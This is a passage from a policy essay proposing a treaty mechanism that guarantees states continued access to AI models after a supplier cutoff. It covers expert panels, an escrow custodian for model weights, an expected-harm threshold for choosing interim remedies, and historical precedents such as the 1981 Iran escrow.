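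| 10 | The panel holds an online hearing |
| 14 | The panel gives its provisional binding finding, with short reasons, and instructs the custodian |
| 21 | The reviewer rules on any objection to the panel's authority |
| 84 | The panel confirms, changes or withdraws the finding, with full reasons |

On day 0 the chair would act before hearing from the supplier, because a warning could give someone time to delete records. The ICC's 2026 rules also allow emergency arbitrators to make an order before hearing from the other parties. The ICC gives the destruction of evidence as an example of when this may be necessary. The arbitrator must hear the other parties immediately afterwards and reconsider the order if they have a good answer.

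The Fable 5 suspension shows why the order on day 3 matters. Under the sample trigger, a foreign state could have filed its notice on 15 June 2026. The chair could have ordered service to resume on 18 June, but the panel's finding would not have come until 29 June, a day before the US government lifted its controls. A panel has more time when the provider announces a cutoff in advance. If Cursor had been a state with a guarantee, it could have filed on the day OpenAI gave notice and received a finding 62 days before the proposed shutoff.

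FIDIC's boards have 84 days, and a panel that takes 14 would have to be much less thorough. Under the ICC's rules for dispute boards, the responding party has 30 days just to answer. Here the supplier would have five, too few to hire an outside expert and have the expert test anything difficult. Nobody would get a second round of written argument. The engineers could say with confidence that access fell to 60 percent on Monday morning, but they might have only a rough idea of how much an attack, a faulty update and the state's own software each contributed.

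The finding on day 14 would therefore be provisional, and the panel would use the rest of the 84 days to check it. Even this timetable may be optimistic, since some dispute boards take far longer than their rules allow. If the panel missed day 14, the chair's order would continue so that the supplier gained nothing from the delay, but it would lapse on day 28 so that a weak claim could not keep the order in force indefinitely.

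### Ranking the remedies

A panel that has had two weeks to consider the evidence will sometimes be wrong, so it should start with the remedies that are easiest to undo.

| Remedy | How it ends | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving logs | Both sides delete the extra records | Almost nothing |
| Continuing the existing service | The supplier switches it off | Any misuse while it ran |
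| Metered access to substitute capacity | The custodian closes the account | Any misuse, and the exposure of the state's data to a new operator |
| Hosted use of escrowed weights | The custodian stops the model | The above, and any theft of the weights |
| Handing over the weights | It does not end | The state may keep copies forever |

An order to continue the existing service would change the least. The supplier would keep the model on its own machines, monitor for misuse and receive the contract price. Similarly, a conciliator under the Energy Charter Treaty can set interim terms that keep gas flowing while governments dispute the transit fee.

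If the supplier can't or won't continue, the custodian can give the state a measured share of substitute capacity, using chips the custodian has reserved in advance to run a comparable model. The tax office in the earlier example could send up to 2,000 requests a minute and would pay for those it sent. It would have to adapt its software to the new model, and some of its work would probably suffer.

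With hosted use, the custodian runs its copy of the supplier's model. The state sends requests and gets answers but never has the weights. When the order expires, the custodian stops the model, which returns the supplier to its earlier position unless someone has stolen the file. Giving the state the weights would remove this protection.

Of the ranked ways to restore the state's service, the easiest to reverse also depends most on the supplier, which has to keep the service running every day. A state that holds the weights needs nothing more from the supplier, so the supplier cannot take them back. Substitute capacity and hosted use lie between these extremes, because a custodian can start and stop them.

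### How sure the panel has to be

American courts have a formula for deciding under this kind of uncertainty. In June 1985, a financially troubled maker of surgical staplers announced that it was treating its exclusive distributor's contract as ended, one day after the contract had renewed. A judge ordered the manufacturer to keep dealing with the distributor until the trial. On appeal, Posner (1986) explained in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* that a judge should choose the course that minimises the expected harm from a mistake. The judge compares the harm of wrongly refusing the order, multiplied by the chance that refusing is wrong, with the harm of wrongly granting it, multiplied by the chance that granting is wrong.

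For a cutoff claim, it helps to separate harm that builds up daily from harm that happens once and is permanent. The panel would order relief if

p·h·T > (1 − p)(c·T + K)

Here p is the chance that the claim is sound, h is the claimant's daily harm without relief, and T is the number of days until the award. The supplier's daily cost of providing relief is c, and K is the irreversible loss if the order was wrong. The left side is the expected loss from refusing relief, and the right side is the expected loss from granting it. The supplier's costs count only if the claim is unsound, because otherwise the supplier owed the service anyway.

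Suppose, as an invented example, that the state loses $5 million a day without relief, relief costs the supplier $1 million a day, and the award will take 600 days. Wrongly refusing relief would cost $3,000 million. Wrongly ordering metered access would cost $600 million, because K is zero. The two expected costs are equal when p is 600 divided by 3,600, or about 0.17, so the panel should order metered access if it thinks the claim's chance of success is higher than 0.17.

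Now suppose the permanent loss from releasing the weights is 10,000, or $10 billion. Wrongly ordering their release would cost 10,600, and p would have to exceed 10,600 divided by 13,600, or about 0.78. Hosted use falls between the two. With a 5 percent chance that someone steals the weights from the custodian, the expected permanent loss is 500.

| Remedy | K | Cost if wrongly ordered | Order it if p exceeds about |
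|---|---|---|---|
| Metered access | 0 | 600 | 0.17 |
| Hosted use | 500 | 1,100 | 0.27 |
| Handing over the weights | 10,000 | 10,600 | 0.78 |

The panel has to estimate p for the whole claim, including the legal questions. It may be 90 percent sure that access fell below the threshold, but think the supplier has an even chance of succeeding with the security exception. If the two questions are independent, p is 0.45. That is high enough to order metered access or hosted use, but not to order the supplier to hand over the weights.

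The length of the case doesn't affect the threshold for metered access, because both sides' losses grow at a constant rate, but it greatly affects the threshold for releasing the weights. The ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules 2014 Mediation Rules* (2026) offer parties who agree to it a procedure designed to resolve a dispute within three months of the first case management conference. If T were 90 days, the threshold for releasing the weights would rise to about 0.96. If the award took 1,200 days, it would fall to about 0.65. Delay therefore strengthens the case for releasing the weights, the most dangerous remedy, so a supplier that drags out the arbitration weakens its own position.

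Even 0.78 is probably too low, because the rule compares each remedy with doing nothing, although the panel could have ordered something milder. Suppose metered access already prevents four-fifths of the state's harm. Releasing the weights instead would prevent only 1 more a day, or 600 over the whole period, while still risking 10,000. If the supplier's daily cost is the same either way, p would have to exceed about 0.94.

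The second reason is that the rule depends on the terms of the agreement. The rule leaves out K when the claim is sound, which makes sense only if the supplier promised to give up its weights after a cutoff. If the supplier promised only service, releasing the weights takes something it never owed, even when the state is right. K then counts in every case, and with these numbers the panel should not release the weights even if it is certain that the claim is sound.

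All this suggests leaving the handover to the final tribunal. On day 14 the panel could order any of the other four remedies.

### What the rule leaves out

Posner did not offer his formula as a new legal test, and he acknowledged that judges usually can't put numbers on its factors. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, a law review article replying to him, calls his effort an "abomination" and urges courts to resist any further attempt to quantify procedure.

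The objection has some force here, because K is a guess. The threshold is about 0.65 if releasing a model would cost its supplier $5 billion, and about 0.94 if it would cost $50 billion. The panel could not tell which figure was right, but it could still use the rule to rank the remedies, because handing over the weights requires far more certainty than metered access at either figure.

The parties also have reasons to exaggerate. A state that raised its claimed loss from 5 a day to 20 would cut the threshold for metered access to about 0.05 and the threshold for the weights to about 0.47. The supplier can inflate K just as easily. One defence is to fix the values, or at least upper limits for them, when the parties sign the agreement and neither knows what dispute will arise. Another is to compare a party's claims with what it has spent. A ministry that says each day without the model costs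 it $20 million will have trouble explaining why it never paid $1 million a day for a backup.

Counting harm in money also favours the rich. A bank's trading system in a wealthy country may lose more dollars in an hour than a poor country's rural clinics lose in a month, though the clinics' patients are worse off. The UN's Model Law on arbitration (UNCITRAL, 1985) partly avoids this problem. A test for interim measures, added later, requires harm that an award of damages could not adequately repair. Damages can repair lost trading profits but not a missed diagnosis. That harm must also substantially outweigh the harm to the other side, which is stricter than Posner's simple comparison.

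In the stapler case, the distributor's loss was irreparable mainly because the supplier was insolvent and would probably never pay damages. A state is in much the same position as the distributor when its opponent can ignore an award.

The rule does not deal with pressure outside the case either. The supplier's government might answer an order with tariffs or a cut in aid, and a dependent state that expects this may never file a claim, which no formula for deciding claims can fix. The rule can more easily include harm to outsiders, which Posner would add to whichever side of the comparison it belongs on. If continued service might help criminals attack hospitals in other countries, the panel should count that risk against the order.

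### Compliance through the custodian

A finding is of little use if the losing state can ignore it. According to scholars cited in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, states have obeyed the International Court of Justice's interim orders only about half the time since 2001, when the Court confirmed that such orders are binding. India immediately rejected the limits on concreting at Ratle. The panel's finding should therefore serve as the custodian's instruction to act, so that it takes effect without the losing state's cooperation.

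The United States and Iran used this method in 1981 to end the detention of 52 Americans in Iran. The United States moved frozen Iranian assets into escrow, with Algeria's central bank as the agent and the Bank of England holding the accounts. After the Algerian bank learned that the Americans had left Iran safely, it instructed the Bank of England, which transferred $3.667 billion (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1986). The two governments had good reason to distrust each other, but by then neither had to do anything. The Americans' departure was, however, much easier to confirm than the cause of a network failure.

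For AI access, the agreement would list the instructions that the custodian must follow. In its finding, the panel would specify one of these instructions, the amount of capacity and an end date, and at least two members would sign the finding electronically. The custodian would check the signatures and confirm that the instruction was on the list, then act within 24 hours. It would not consider whether the panel was right. Access would stop automatically on the end date unless the panel had extended the order.

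The weights would stay encrypted until then. The parties could split the key among the panel members and the custodian so that none of them could unlock the file alone. This would make the weights harder to steal from storage, but the custodian has to decrypt them to run the model, so the risk of theft returns whenever hosted use begins.

The custodian's contract needs as much care as the treaty. Under the agreement that governed the Iranian accounts, neither the escrow agent nor the bank holding the money was bound by a tribunal decision that harmed its rights. A custodian with a similar clause could refuse to act for fear of a lawsuit, so the governments should promise to cover its costs and protect it from liability when it follows a properly signed finding.

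Governments have accepted automatic consequences before. Under a 2015 Security Council resolution, any participant in the nuclear agreement with Iran could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could not block their return, because it could veto only the resolution to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest (2026) cite this in *Demonstrating Restraint* as a precedent for self-executing penalties. When Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, however, Iran, Russia and China declared the result invalid. Sanctions work only if governments apply them, whereas a custodian that already controls the chips can carry out its instruction itself.

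### Where the design breaks down

The government that controls the territory can still send police to the custodian's building. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). A custodian in the United States would have been just as exposed, and the chair's order on day 3 would have come too late to help.

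Moving the custodian abroad solves only part of the problem. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered transfers between foreign countries as well as exports from the United States, and treated giving someone access to the model as an export. A custodian in Switzerland might therefore break American law by answering a single request from a foreign ministry, even though American officials could not easily shut down its machines. The supplier's government could grant a licence when the weights are deposited and promise not to withdraw it during a case, but it could break that promise.

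Two sites in different countries would make a seizure harder. Patell and Guest suggest that if a powerful state tried to take its property back from escrow by force, the holder could destroy it first. That would serve their purpose, which is to punish the state that broke its word, but in an access guarantee it would punish the user, who would be left with nothing.

Deposits also run down if nobody replenishes them. Under the 1981 settlement, Iran agreed to keep at least $500 million in a Security Account that paid awards against it. The account could pay awards without Iran's help, but Iran had to top it up. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) records that the balance fell to about $254 million on 5 November 1992 after some large awards, and was still below the minimum eight years later. Iran argued that the money left was enough to pay every remaining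 claim. The United States brought the matter to the tribunal in 1993 but did not get a decision until December 2000.

A supplier that stopped sending new models to the custodian could make Iran's argument, saying that last year's version was good enough for a tax office. Money in an account keeps most of its value, but a two-year-old model may be far behind those in use elsewhere. The panel should therefore check the deposited models while relations are good. It could apply the 30-day deadline for new models to the deposit as well, and run the monitor's fixed tasks to check that the copy works. If the supplier missed the deadline, the custodian would buy substitute capacity for the state with part of a cash deposit that the supplier had paid at the start.

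The greatest obstacle is that the supplier may never sign. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much of its sovereignty today, even for measures intended to protect it from war. Access for a foreign tax office is a much weaker reason to do so.

Some versions would require less from the supplier. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and continue to use them remotely. The host country could seize the chips if the United States broke its commitments. If this arrangement were adapted to an access guarantee, the supplier would earn money from the chips in normal times, and the custodian would assign them to the claimant after a finding against the supplier. No model weights would have to be in escrow, because the custodian could run a different model on the chips.

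States that want a guarantee can also offer something in return, such as cheap electricity, sites for data centres or a long purchase contract. Dispute boards spread largely because owners wanted loans from lenders that required them. If no offer is good enough, several states could jointly pay for reserve capacity and run models with published weights. They would not need a supplier's consent, and a technical panel could still decide which state was entitled to use the reserve. The models would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones, but a tax office can often manage with a weaker model for a few months.

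### Capture, secrecy and strategic claims

Most people who understand the largest AI systems have worked for a company that builds them, so panel members might have to judge a former employer that they hope to work for again. Ordinary disclosure rules do not remove such loyalties, and FIDIC had to relax its independence test, perhaps because there were so few candidates. The single six-year term would at least remove the need to please whoever controls reappointment. The agreement could also bar members from taking money from any AI supplier during their term and for three years afterwards, and set their pay high enough to make this acceptable. Members could also be engineers from cloud companies, telecommunications firms and national laboratories, who can read a server log as well as anyone at an AI company. The parties should settle all challenges to members before a dispute arises, because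 a challenge during a 14-day case would use up the time available.

The panel's use of secret evidence raises a different worry, because if an inspector reports only that the evidence supports the supplier, the state that lost its service has to take this on trust. Without a panel, however, that state would have even less information. After the Fable 5 order, a White House adviser said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive had refused. According to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world’s best AI model*, a source at Anthropic described only an unspecified threat to national security, and the company did not mention any refusal. Foreign customers had no way to check either account.

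The panel could publish how far access fell, whether an inspector had confirmed the stated ground, and what it had ordered. It would leave out the method of attack, because publishing it might help criminals. *The ICJ's new rules on provisional measures reports* (2026) explains that the International Court of Justice amended its rules, with effect from 2 February 2026, to make public the parties' reports on how they have carried out its interim orders. A custodian could publish similar reports on what it had switched on and when.

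Finally, a quick and generous remedy may attract bad claims. At a threshold of 0.17, the panel would grant metered access to some states with only a one-in-six chance of winning before the tribunal. This keeps the expected harm from mistakes low in each case, but a government that knows the threshold might file a weak claim just to keep its service for another two years, or provoke a suspension by misusing the model.

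A failed claim should be expensive for the state that brought it. The state would pay the contract price for everything it used under the order and provide security for the supplier's other losses, as the distributor in the stapler case did with a $5 million bond. In 2002, a United Nations working group on the Model Law agreed that such security should be mandatory and that a party who obtained an unjustified order should be strictly liable, and so have to pay for the damage even if it had acted in good faith. But the version adopted in 2006 generally left security to the arbitrators' discretion. For AI access the stricter rule seems better, at least between wealthy states. If the order cost the supplier $1 million a day, security for the first 84 days would be $84 million. A poor state could not easily find that much, so the members of the agreement would need a common fund to provide it.

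A supplier could also abuse the procedure by restoring service the day before the hearing, having the case dismissed, and cutting the state off again a week later. The panel should therefore be able to complete its finding after service returns and to keep an order in force for a minimum period, perhaps 90 days.
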